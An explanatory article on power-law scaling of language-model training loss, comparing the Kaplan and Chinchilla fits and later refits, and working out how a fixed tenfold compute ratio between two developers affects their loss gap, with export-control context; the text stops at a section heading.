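# Power-law scaling of training loss and what a fixed compute ratio implies for an AI capability gap

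## What are training loss, the entropy floor and a compute ratio?

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates the quality of a neural network's predictions to the resources used to train it. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, one of those resources is compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the training run. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that prediction error fell smoothly as models, datasets and compute grew, with some trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer can use such a trend to estimate how well a model will predict text before paying to train it. The same trend can help estimate whether a developer that always has ten times the compute of another will see its lead shrink, hold or grow as both scale up.

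That depends on how one measures the lead, and the usual measures start from the model's loss.

### Loss and perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments). Given some text, it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

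The loss (L) is the score for this task. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all positions. It is measured in nats per token, where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the recipe with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Treat each word as one token, start the model off with "I", and suppose it gives the three remaining words these (invented) probabilities:

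| Next token | Probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|
| really | 1/4 | 1.386 |
| like | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| chocolate | 1/8 | 2.079 |

The negative logs add up to 4.159, and dividing by the three tokens gives a loss of 1.386. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here e^1.386 = 4, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. The perplexity can also be calculated directly from the probabilities. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the reciprocal is 4.

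Because of the logarithm, a token adds a lot to the loss when the model gives it a very low probability. If the model had given "chocolate" a probability of 1/1000, that token would have had a loss of 6.908 nats, the average loss would have risen to 2.996, and the perplexity would have risen from 4 to 20.

Two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. Kaplan and colleagues warn that the constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and tokenisation and so have no fundamental meaning. The text should also be new to the model, since a model can memorise what it trained on. In large runs, training loss often meets this condition. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) used the smoothed training loss as an unbiased estimate of the loss on unseen text. This was possible because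 the corpus held more tokens than any of the models trained on, so each batch was new to the model.

### The entropy floor

To reach a loss of zero, a model would have to assign a probability of 1 to every token that comes next. No model can do that on ordinary text, because the beginning of a sentence doesn't determine the rest of it. After "I really like", one writer continues with "chocolate" and another with "tea".

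Suppose the next token is "chocolate" half the time, "tea" a quarter of the time and "you" a quarter of the time. A perfect model would output exactly those probabilities. Its average loss at this position would be 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.25 × 1.386 + 0.25 × 1.386, or 1.040 nats. This is the entropy of the next token, and it measures how much the writers vary. A worse model might give "chocolate" 1/4, "tea" 1/4 and "you" 1/2. Its average loss would be 0.5 × 1.386 + 0.25 × 1.386 + 0.25 × 0.693, or 1.213 nats. The extra 0.173 nats comes from the model's incorrect probabilities.

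The same split works for any text and any model. Write P for the true probabilities of the next token and Q for the model's, and sum over the vocabulary:

L = −Σ P ln Q = −Σ P ln P + Σ P ln(P/Q)

The term −Σ P ln P is the entropy of the text, and Σ P ln(P/Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the text. The entropy does not depend on Q, so changing the model cannot change it. The divergence is never negative, because ln x is at most x − 1 and so Σ P ln(Q/P) is at most ΣQ − ΣP, which is zero. It equals zero only when Q equals P everywhere. Better training can therefore lower the loss towards the entropy but not below it.

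Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, gave the two parts their common names, irreducible and reducible loss. The irreducible part is the entropy floor (E), and the reducible loss (R) is L minus E. Experimenters observe only L. They estimate E by fitting a curve that includes a constant term and treating that constant as the entropy. Henighan and colleagues note that this assumes an infinitely large model with unlimited data could match the true distribution exactly. For pictures shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, the estimate was good enough to show that models with a billion parameters came within a few nats per image of the floor. The team could not obtain a meaningful estimate for language in 2020, and the value for language is still a weak point in any argument that relies on it.

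The floor depends on the context as well as the text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines it as a conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the output that remains once the input is known. Adding relevant information to the input, such as the codebase a programmer is working in, removes some of that uncertainty. Majumdar notes that many programs, with different variable names, formatting or algorithms, satisfy the same specification, so the entropy of the code as a string of tokens stays above zero even when the specification fully determines what the program must do. A model could write a correct program every time and still have a positive loss, because it can't predict with certainty which correct program a given human wrote.

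### Training compute

For the transformer, the architecture in all these experiments, a short formula gives the approximate compute of a training run:

C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes about 2N operations. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, 4N. The total is about 6N per token, or 6ND for all D tokens. Kaplan and colleagues use this estimate, leaving out the embedding parameters (the tables that turn tokens into vectors) and the part of the computation that grows with the length of the context, which was small in their models.

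Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. For an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, it gives about 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues describe the two budgets as the same and put Gopher's at 5.76 × 10^23, so the approximation is about an eighth too low for Gopher. An error of that size hardly matters when comparing budgets that differ by factors of ten.

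Chinchilla nonetheless beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. Compute alone therefore doesn't determine the loss. The same amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more, and some splits waste much of it. A run is compute-optimal when its split gives the lowest loss for the compute used. Formulas that express loss as a function of compute alone usually assume such a split.

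### Power laws and straight lines

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Kaplan and colleagues found, for instance, that doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, whether the model was small or large to begin with. For reducible loss and compute the law reads

R = K × C^(−γ)

where K is a fitted constant and γ, the compute exponent, sets how fast the reducible loss falls. Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln R = ln K − γ ln C. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, this is a straight line with slope −γ.

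The full loss is E + K × C^(−γ), and its logarithm doesn't simplify in this way. Some made-up numbers show what happens. Let the floor be 2 nats, and let every hundredfold increase in compute halve the reducible loss (an exponent of about 0.15):

| Compute (relative) | Reducible loss R | Full loss L | R relative to row above | L relative to row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 3.000 | | |
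| 100 | 0.500 | 2.500 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.250 | 2.250 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.125 | 2.125 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

Each row is one equal step to the right on the logarithmic axis. The reducible loss drops by the same factor at every step, so its plot is a straight line. The full loss drops by less each time, and its curve flattens towards 2. Henighan and colleagues therefore subtracted the fitted floor before plotting loss against compute for images, video and mathematics, and got very nearly straight lines. For language they had no floor to subtract, so they plotted the full loss.

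Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law with no floor to the full loss of language models, and it held throughout their range. They saw no flattening, though they noted that it would have to come before the loss reached zero. When the loss is far above its floor, a curve that bends is hard to tell from a straight line on log-log axes. This makes the floor easy to ignore when fitting data and is one reason published fits differ on how much of today's loss is reducible.

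### Two developers and a fixed ratio

The leader is the developer with more compute, and the follower is the other developer. The compute ratio (r) is the leader's training compute divided by the follower's. If r stays at 10, the follower trains with 10^24 FLOP when the leader trains with 10^25, and with 10^26 when the leader reaches 10^27. In the simplest case, both train compute-optimally with equally good methods and data, so the same formula applies to both, at different points on its curve. Real rivals won't meet these conditions exactly, which can change the result.

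Two obvious ways to compare their models are the absolute loss gap and the reducible-loss ratio. The absolute loss gap is the follower's loss minus the leader's, in nats per token. The floor E cancels in the subtraction, so anyone who can test both models on the same text can measure this gap without knowing E. The reducible-loss ratio is the leader's reducible loss divided by the follower's, which gives the leader's avoidable error as a fraction of the follower's. Calculating it requires a value for E. The two measures may not change together as both developers scale up, and much of the disagreement about compute advantages is about which one matters, if either does.

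Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will make capabilities converge, so that even a company that scales exponentially faster than its rivals ends up with little advantage. The same three researchers, with two new lead co-authors, qualified this claim in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They still find that the gap in loss shrinks, but they show that on other measures of performance the frontier models extend their lead forever. In both papers the frontier developer raises its investment exponentially while the "meek" one spends a constant amount, so r keeps growing instead of staying fixed. A gap that closes under those conditions also closes when r is fixed, but a gap that persists under them may or may not close at a fixed ratio.

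### Why the question matters for export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), describes the strategy as denying powerful AI compute to strategic rivals. In practice, such controls hold a rival's compute to some fraction of the American total rather than to zero. That fraction may be fairly stable. AI Futures Project's *why america wins* put China's share of the world's AI compute at about 15% and forecast that it would stay near that level through 2027, even with smuggling and more domestic production. People disagree about what a constant fraction achieves. If it keeps the capability gap constant, the controls preserve the American lead for as long as they last. If the gap closes anyway, the controls only delay that, and the lost sales and diplomatic friction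 don't shrink as the gap does. The policy choice is still open, since Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes Washington as torn between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement.

Two AI data centres give a sense of the size of r. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the computing capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They put it at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which is a ratio of about 14. Their central estimate for Horinger is the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. If Colossus 2 is held at its estimated size, that interval gives a ratio of about 8 to 31.

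The figure is for two sites, not two countries. A country can have many data centres, and a developer can divide a site's chips between training new models and running existing ones. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) says that it is harder for export controls to affect an individual training run than an entire ecosystem. A government with a small share of the world's chips can still concentrate them on one model. The compute ratio between the two countries' largest training runs would then be well below the ratio between their total compute.

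## What formulas did the Kaplan and Chinchilla papers fit?

How much a tenfold compute advantage reduces loss depends on the exponent γ and on whether the formula has a floor. Most later arguments take their numbers from two papers. The formula in OpenAI's 2020 paper has no floor and an exponent near 0.05. The one in DeepMind's 2022 paper has a floor and implies an exponent about three times as large. Most of the difference comes from what the researchers counted and which curve they fitted.

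### The 2020 power laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to, about 23 billion tokens in all. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings, and the training sets from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion. The team also varied the depth and width of the network, the length of the context and the batch size, which is the number of tokens a model processes between two updates of its parameters. Shape mattered very little. With the number of parameters fixed, they could change the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 and the loss moved by only a few per cent. This let them write the loss as a function of scale alone, with one law for each resource:

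L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c/D)^0.095

L(C) = (C_c/C)^0.050

N_c, D_c and C_c are fitted constants. Each law applies only when the other resources don't limit performance. For the parameter law, Kaplan et al. trained models of many sizes on the whole dataset, almost to convergence. For the data law, they trained one large model on subsets of different sizes and stopped each run when its test loss stopped falling. For the compute law, they looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss at each compute budget.

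The Kaplan paper gives two exponents for compute. The first, 0.057, came from fitting runs that all used a batch size of about half a million tokens. That batch size wasted compute in many of the runs, because above a critical size, extra tokens in a batch improve each update only slightly. Kaplan's team estimated how much compute each run would have needed with small batches, refitted the curve and got 0.050, which they recommended for predictions. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89 with an exponent of 0.050 and by 0.88 with 0.057. Neither formula includes a constant minimum loss, so these factors apply to the whole loss.

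Another formula covers models that are short of both parameters and data:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

Here α_N and α_D are the parameter and data exponents. Because the outer exponent applies to the whole sum, the benefit of extra data depends on the size of the model. The Chinchilla formula lacks this dependence, and a 2026 paper reintroduced it.

Kaplan et al. also worked out how to split a growing compute budget C between model size and training tokens. The best model size grew as C^0.73, so the number of tokens grew as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a model more than five times as large on less than twice as much text.

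### Where the power law had to fail

Kaplan and colleagues noted that the entropy of language must eventually flatten the loss curve. They also found that two of their own laws contradict each other, and would do so even if the entropy were zero.

In compute-efficient training, the amount of data grows only as about C^0.26. Under the data law, the lowest loss a dataset allows falls as D^(−0.095), so the loss can fall no faster than about C^(−0.03). But under the compute law, it falls as C^(−0.050). The two curves must eventually cross, and beyond the crossing the compute law predicts a loss below the minimum the data law gives for that much text.

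Kaplan et al. put the crossing at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days (8.6 × 10^23 FLOP), with 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. These numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way. They conjectured that a transformer there would have extracted all the reliable information in the text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the entropy floor. The crossing was orders of magnitude beyond the models they studied in 2020. Two years later, Chinchilla's training run used about two-thirds of the compute they had estimated for it.

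Most of the contradiction came from the slow growth of the data. If the number of tokens grows as C^0.5, as the Chinchilla paper later recommended, the data law allows the loss to fall as C^(−0.048), and the two laws nearly agree. The argument from entropy still holds, so a pure power law in the full loss can only be an approximation over a limited range.

### Adding a constant

The floors that Henighan and colleagues subtracted from their losses came from fits of the form L = L_∞ + (C_0/C)^γ. Some of their results for compute:

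| Data | Constant L_∞ (nats per token) | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 2.64 | 0.16 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Language | none fitted | 0.048 |

The exponent depends on the data, since it halves between the smallest and the largest of these images. Language has by far the lowest exponent and is the only row without a constant.

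Leaving out the constant lowers the exponent, and a line of calculus gives the size of the effect. If L = E + R and R = K × C^(−γ), the slope of ln L against ln C is

d ln L / d ln C = −γ × R/L

A straight line fitted to the full loss therefore has a slope of −γ times the reducible share of the loss. If the floor is 2 nats, the loss is 3 nats and γ is 0.15, the reducible share is one third and the slope is −0.05. The reducible share shrinks as models improve, so the fitted exponent depends on the size of the models in the experiment.

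*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) tests this on six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the constant changed the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two and the mean squared error of the fit by almost a factor of ten. An exponent of 0.05 for the full loss and 0.15 for the reducible loss can describe the same models. Putting the 2020 exponent into a formula that includes the constant therefore greatly understates how fast the reducible loss falls.

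### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens of web pages, books, news and code. They used three methods to estimate how to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and data.

One method in the Chinchilla paper was to train each model size with four different lengths of run and record the loss throughout. At each of 1,500 compute levels, the size of the model with the lowest loss was taken as the best size. The best size grew as C^0.50, where C is training compute.

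The Chinchilla paper also trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At a given budget, very small models lack capacity and very large ones see too little text, so the plot of loss against size is U-shaped. Fitting a parabola to each curve and taking its lowest point gave an optimal model size proportional to C^0.49, where C is compute.

The remaining method was to fit one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

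L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the entropy of the text. A/N^α is the additional loss of a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters, and B/D^β is the additional loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample. The published coefficients are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Theoretical results on two-layer networks and on the convergence of the training algorithm gave some reason to expect exponents of about 1/2, but both fitted values are lower. The fit implies that the best model size grows as C^0.46.

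γ has to come from the formula, because only the formula predicts a loss for a given budget. The formula was also the weakest of the three estimates. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication by Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original charts. The published coefficients fitted these data badly for two reasons. First, the paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 10^11 tokens. Second, the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this second problem. The refit raised β to 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02, and also raised the estimate of E.

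### From two variables to compute alone

The Chinchilla formula takes N and D as inputs. For compute-optimal training, it reduces to a formula in C alone.

Since C = 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N). Substituting this leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A N^(−α) + B (6N/C)^β

A larger model lowers the A term. It also leaves compute for fewer tokens, which raises the B term. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to N is zero:

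−αA N^(−α−1) + βB (6/C)^β N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and writing D for C/(6N) again gives

αA N^(−α) = βB D^(−β)

This is the only minimum, because L is a sum of a falling and a rising exponential in ln N and is therefore convex. It also means that the parameter term and the data term keep a constant ratio, β to α, at every budget. Solving for N and D:

N = G (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

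G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

Now put these back into the two terms of the loss:

A N^(−α) = A G^(−α) (C/6)^(−αβ/(α+β))

B D^(−β) = B G^β (C/6)^(−αβ/(α+β))

Both contain the same power of C, so they add up to a single power law:

L = E + K × C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β) and K = 6^γ (A G^(−α) + B G^β)

The exponent γ also satisfies 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β. It is smaller than both α and β because extra compute has to be split between adding parameters and adding data. If α and β are equal, γ is half their value.

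| Coefficients | E | A | α | B | β | γ | Tenfold compute multiplies R by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.154 | 0.70 |
| The same, unrounded | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.155 | 0.70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.3478 | 2,085.4 | 0.3658 | 0.178 | 0.66 |

With the refitted numbers, K is about 2,700 and the curve is L = 1.817 + 2,700 × C^(−0.178). For Chinchilla's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the formulas for N and D then give 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens. The team trained 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, a choice based mainly on the paper's other two methods. The original coefficients give only 40 billion parameters, which conflicts with those two methods, and the refit removes that conflict. The refit doesn't determine γ to three decimal places,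 since raising both α and β by one standard error (0.02) would raise γ from 0.178 to 0.188.

### Why the two papers disagreed

The papers' explicit disagreement was over how to divide compute between model size and training data. For ten times the compute, the 2020 paper recommended a model more than five times as large, while the 2022 paper recommended about three times the parameters and three times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run. The 2020 experiments used the same schedule for all models, lasting about 130 billion tokens, so the loss measured early in a run was higher than it would have been if the schedule had been planned to end at that point. This makes training on less data look less effective than it is, and they thought it had helped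 push the 2020 recommendation towards large models.

Two groups checked this in 2024, and both found that other causes mattered more. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, started from the fact that the 2020 paper left embedding parameters out of both N and C. The embedding tables grow in proportion to the network's width, while the rest of the network grows roughly as the cube of the width. The tables are therefore a tiny part of a large model, but they make up half of the total parameters in a model with about 10 million other parameters.

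Leaving out embedding parameters can distort the fitted exponents. Suppose the larger of two compute-optimal runs has 100 times the compute and 10 times the parameters of the smaller, so that parameters grow as compute to the power 0.5. If embeddings make up half of the smaller model and a negligible part of the larger one, leaving them out halves both the parameter count and the calculated compute of the smaller run. The larger run then seems to have 200 times the compute and 20 times the parameters, which raises the exponent to 0.57. The exponent for loss falls, because the same drop in loss is spread over 200 times the compute instead of 100.

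Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training runs for 20 models in the 2020 size range, and analysed them as the 2020 paper had, without embeddings and without a floor. The best model size grew as C^0.74 with the original coefficients and as C^0.78 with the refit, close to the 2020 paper's C^0.73. The loss fell with an exponent of 0.066 or 0.069, depending on the coefficients, roughly in line with the 2020 paper's 0.057. So if the Chinchilla formula is true, the 2020 analysis would give something like the 2020 results. They also trained five real models with less than 5 million parameters each. The exponent for the best model size was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

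Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, took the experimental route, with over 900 training runs on two datasets. They began by reproducing the 2020 set-up, whose exponent for model size had been 0.88 before the correction for batch size, and then changed one thing at a time:

| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
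|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 set-up | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the network's last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It has as many parameters as the token embedding table, and the 2020 paper left out its compute too. Warmup is the initial period in which the learning rate rises to its full value. In the 2020 paper, it lasted 3,000 updates for every model, so some small models reached their best point for a given compute budget before warmup ended.

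Hoffmann and colleagues had considered it important to match the decay to each run, but doing so changed the exponent by only 0.03. The final set-up reproduced the Chinchilla result with a constant learning rate. The schedule was therefore a minor issue for dividing a budget between parameters and data, but it may matter more for γ, since Porian and colleagues found that decay lowered the loss by a growing amount as compute increased. Their curve with a floor, fitted to the runs without decay, had an exponent of about 0.1, which is twice the 2020 value. The missing decay may partly explain why this exponent is well below 0.155. Their models were also much smaller than Chinchilla's, with at most 901 million parameters.

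### Fits since 2025

Newer work supports the Chinchilla advice on how to allocate compute more firmly than it supports any value of γ. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper differ from those implied by the model dimensions listed next to them, by as much as 15.2%. They refitted the formula using three readings of the counts. None of the five coefficients changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter.

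They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by a constant left α almost unchanged. Adding or subtracting a constant produced values of α from 0.199 to 0.481, while β showed no trend. With β at 0.366, that range of α puts γ between 0.13 and 0.21. The extreme cases are unrealistic, since they add or remove about 40 million parameters when the smallest model has 42 million. But including or excluding embeddings is also an additive error, which is why the choice had such a large effect in 2020.

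A more basic challenge concerns the plus sign between the parameter term and the data term. If the two terms simply add, the benefit of a larger model can't depend on how much text it sees. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a paper from Meta, tested this on two grids of training runs: 404 existing runs known as Farseer, and 134 runs of their own. In both, the additive formula fitted well in the middle and badly at the edges, where models had far too much or far too little data for their size. On the Farseer runs they also estimated the interaction between N and D directly from the measured losses. It was non-zero throughout the grid, and raising N and D together mostly lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would add up to. Their alternative puts an exponent around the sum, as the 2020 formula did, while keeping the floor:

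L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. The fits gave k between 0.31 and 0.45. On the Meta grid's three largest runs, which were not used in the fit, the average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%.

The derivation of γ needs only a small change. Since k is positive, the values of N and D that minimise the sum also minimise the sum raised to the power k. The sum falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), so the reducible loss falls with the exponent

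γ = kαβ/(α+β)

Fitted to the Farseer runs, the new formula gives a γ of about 0.07, compared with 0.13 for the additive formula. For the Meta grid, the values are 0.10 and 0.16. The new formula lowers γ by more than a third in both cases, a bigger change than the one from the original Chinchilla coefficients to the refit.

Part of that drop arises because the coupled formula also has a lower floor. More of the loss then counts as reducible, and a larger reducible loss that falls more slowly can produce almost the same curve. Videau and colleagues say that their data determine the total loss but not how it divides between the floor and the decaying term. The strength of the coupling also varies between datasets. For the original Chinchilla measurements and for a set of runs on code, k was between 0.77 and 0.90, and the new formula did about as well as the old one.

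A different test in the same paper may matter more for a comparison by compute alone. Videau and colleagues grouped the Farseer runs by their ratio of tokens to parameters, set aside the eight runs in each group that used the most compute, and predicted their losses from the rest. In the groups near the compute-optimal ratio, a power law in compute plus a constant, fitted to each group separately, had an average error of 0.77%. Their own formula, fitted to all groups at once, had an error of 0.88%, and the additive Chinchilla formula had an error of 3.47%. So E + K × C^(−γ) can predict loss well for a developer that keeps to one recipe, even where the two-variable formula behind it does not.

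None of this explains why the loss should follow a power law, a fundamental question that *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls unclear. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) offers one approach, based on the hypothesis that the entropy of the next token falls as a power law as the context gets longer. It treats a better model as one that can use more of the context. Without an accepted derivation, nothing guarantees that an exponent fitted at one scale will hold at another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats the formula as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. Applying the 2026 fit to a budget of 10^25 FLOP means extrapolating to more than a thousand times the compute of the largest Farseer run behind it, which used 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

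## What does a fixed compute ratio do to the gap in loss?

With the refitted Chinchilla coefficients, a developer that always trains with ten times its rival's compute has about two-thirds of the rival's reducible loss. But its lead in nats per token shrinks by about a third each time both developers' compute grows tenfold. Both results follow from the loss formula E + K × C^(−γ).

A tenfold compute ratio is realistic. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many Chinese and open-model companies as having around a tenth of the compute of frontier companies. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on compute than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The essay also gives an estimate of 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and a speculative 4 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's o1.

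### One curve, two points

Let the follower train with compute C and the leader with rC. In the simplest case, in which one curve describes both developers, their reducible losses are

R_follower = K × C^(−γ)

R_leader = K × (rC)^(−γ) = r^(−γ) × K × C^(−γ)

Dividing the leader's reducible loss by the follower's removes both K and C:

R_leader / R_follower = r^(−γ)

Subtracting the leader's full loss from the follower's removes the floor E, but C stays:

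L_follower − L_leader = K × C^(−γ) × (1 − r^(−γ))

The reducible-loss ratio depends only on r and γ, so it is the same for small models and large ones. The absolute gap is the follower's reducible loss times the constant 1 − r^(−γ). As C grows, both the reducible loss and the gap approach zero.

On a chart of reducible loss against compute with logarithmic axes, the two developers are points on a straight line. They are ln r apart horizontally and γ ln r apart vertically, wherever they are on the line. If the vertical axis is linear instead, the line becomes a curve that flattens out, and the same horizontal distance corresponds to a smaller difference in loss as compute grows.

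*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) calls the scaling law a "ratio law" because it relates a proportional change in compute to a change in loss, and doesn't determine what capability a given budget will produce. Lu follows one developer over time and divides its current reducible loss by its initial reducible loss. The reducible-loss ratio used here has the same form, but compares two developers at the same moment.

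The result also holds when methods improve, as long as both developers benefit equally. If a new technique makes each operation worth *a* operations under the old method, both reducible losses are multiplied by *a*^(−γ), so their ratio doesn't change and the gap shrinks by the same factor. Epoch AI makes the point about compute itself, saying that a tenfold gap stays tenfold if a trick helps both sides equally. Real techniques may not help both sides equally.

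### A tenfold lead in numbers

In the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, K is about 2,700 and γ is about 0.178. With r = 10, the leader's reducible loss is 10^(−0.178) ≈ 0.66 times the follower's. The table uses the unrounded coefficients and gives losses in nats per token.

| Follower's compute (FLOP) | Leader's compute (FLOP) | Follower's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Absolute loss gap | Reducible-loss ratio |
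|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 10^25 | 0.143 | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.66 |
| 10^25 | 10^26 | 0.095 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.66 |
| 10^26 | 10^27 | 0.063 | 0.042 | 0.021 | 0.66 |
| 10^27 | 10^28 | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.66 |

Adding the floor of 1.817 gives the full losses. In the first row they are 1.960 for the follower and 1.912 for the leader, or perplexities of 7.10 and 6.76. In the last row the perplexities are 6.42 and 6.33. Measured as a number of equally likely next tokens, the follower's average uncertainty exceeds the leader's by about a third of a token in the first row and less than a tenth in the last.

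When the follower reaches 10^25 FLOP, it has the loss that the leader had one row earlier in the table, so the gaps are the drops in loss from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, from 10^25 to 10^26, and so on. However many drops there are, their total can't exceed the reducible loss at 10^24 FLOP, which is 0.143 nats, so they must shrink towards zero. This would be true of any falling curve with a lower limit. Under a power law, each drop is also the same fraction of the one before.

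For any r, the gap also cannot exceed the follower's reducible loss, since even a leader with unlimited compute could only reach the floor. A follower at 10^24 FLOP can be at most 0.143 nats behind, and one at 10^27 at most 0.042. A tenfold compute advantage gives the leader about a third of that maximum, and larger ratios widen the gap slowly. At the ratio of about 14 between the Colossus 2 and Horinger data centres, the leader's reducible loss would be 0.62 times the follower's. That fraction falls only from 0.69 to 0.54 as the ratio rises across its uncertainty range of 8 to 31. The leader would need about 49 times the follower's compute to have half its reducible loss.

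Closing the gap takes more compute as the gap shrinks. To match the leader, the follower always needs additional compute equal to nine times what it already has, which is 9 × 10^24 FLOP in the first row and 9 × 10^27 in the last. A fixed improvement in loss also requires a larger proportional increase in compute at larger scales. Lowering the loss by 0.01 nats takes about 1.5 times the original compute for a model at 10^24 FLOP and 4.7 times for a model at 10^27.

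The third decimal place in the table is not very reliable. Besiroglu and colleagues read the losses from a colour scale with 256 shades, so each point is precise only to about 0.01 nats, and the gap in the last row is barely larger than that. Fitting 240 points averages out some of the error, but the table also extrapolates a long way. The largest fixed budget Hoffmann and colleagues tested was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1/300 of the follower's compute in the first row.

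Other fits change the size of the effect but not its direction, because any positive γ gives a constant ratio of reducible losses and a gap that shrinks toward zero as compute grows. The original Chinchilla coefficients give a ratio of 0.70, with gaps of 0.062 nats in the first row and 0.021 in the last. The lower exponents from Meta's coupled formula, about 0.07 and 0.10, give ratios of 0.85 and 0.79, so the gap shrinks by only 15% or 21% per tenfold increase in compute.

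### The floor is not what closes the gap

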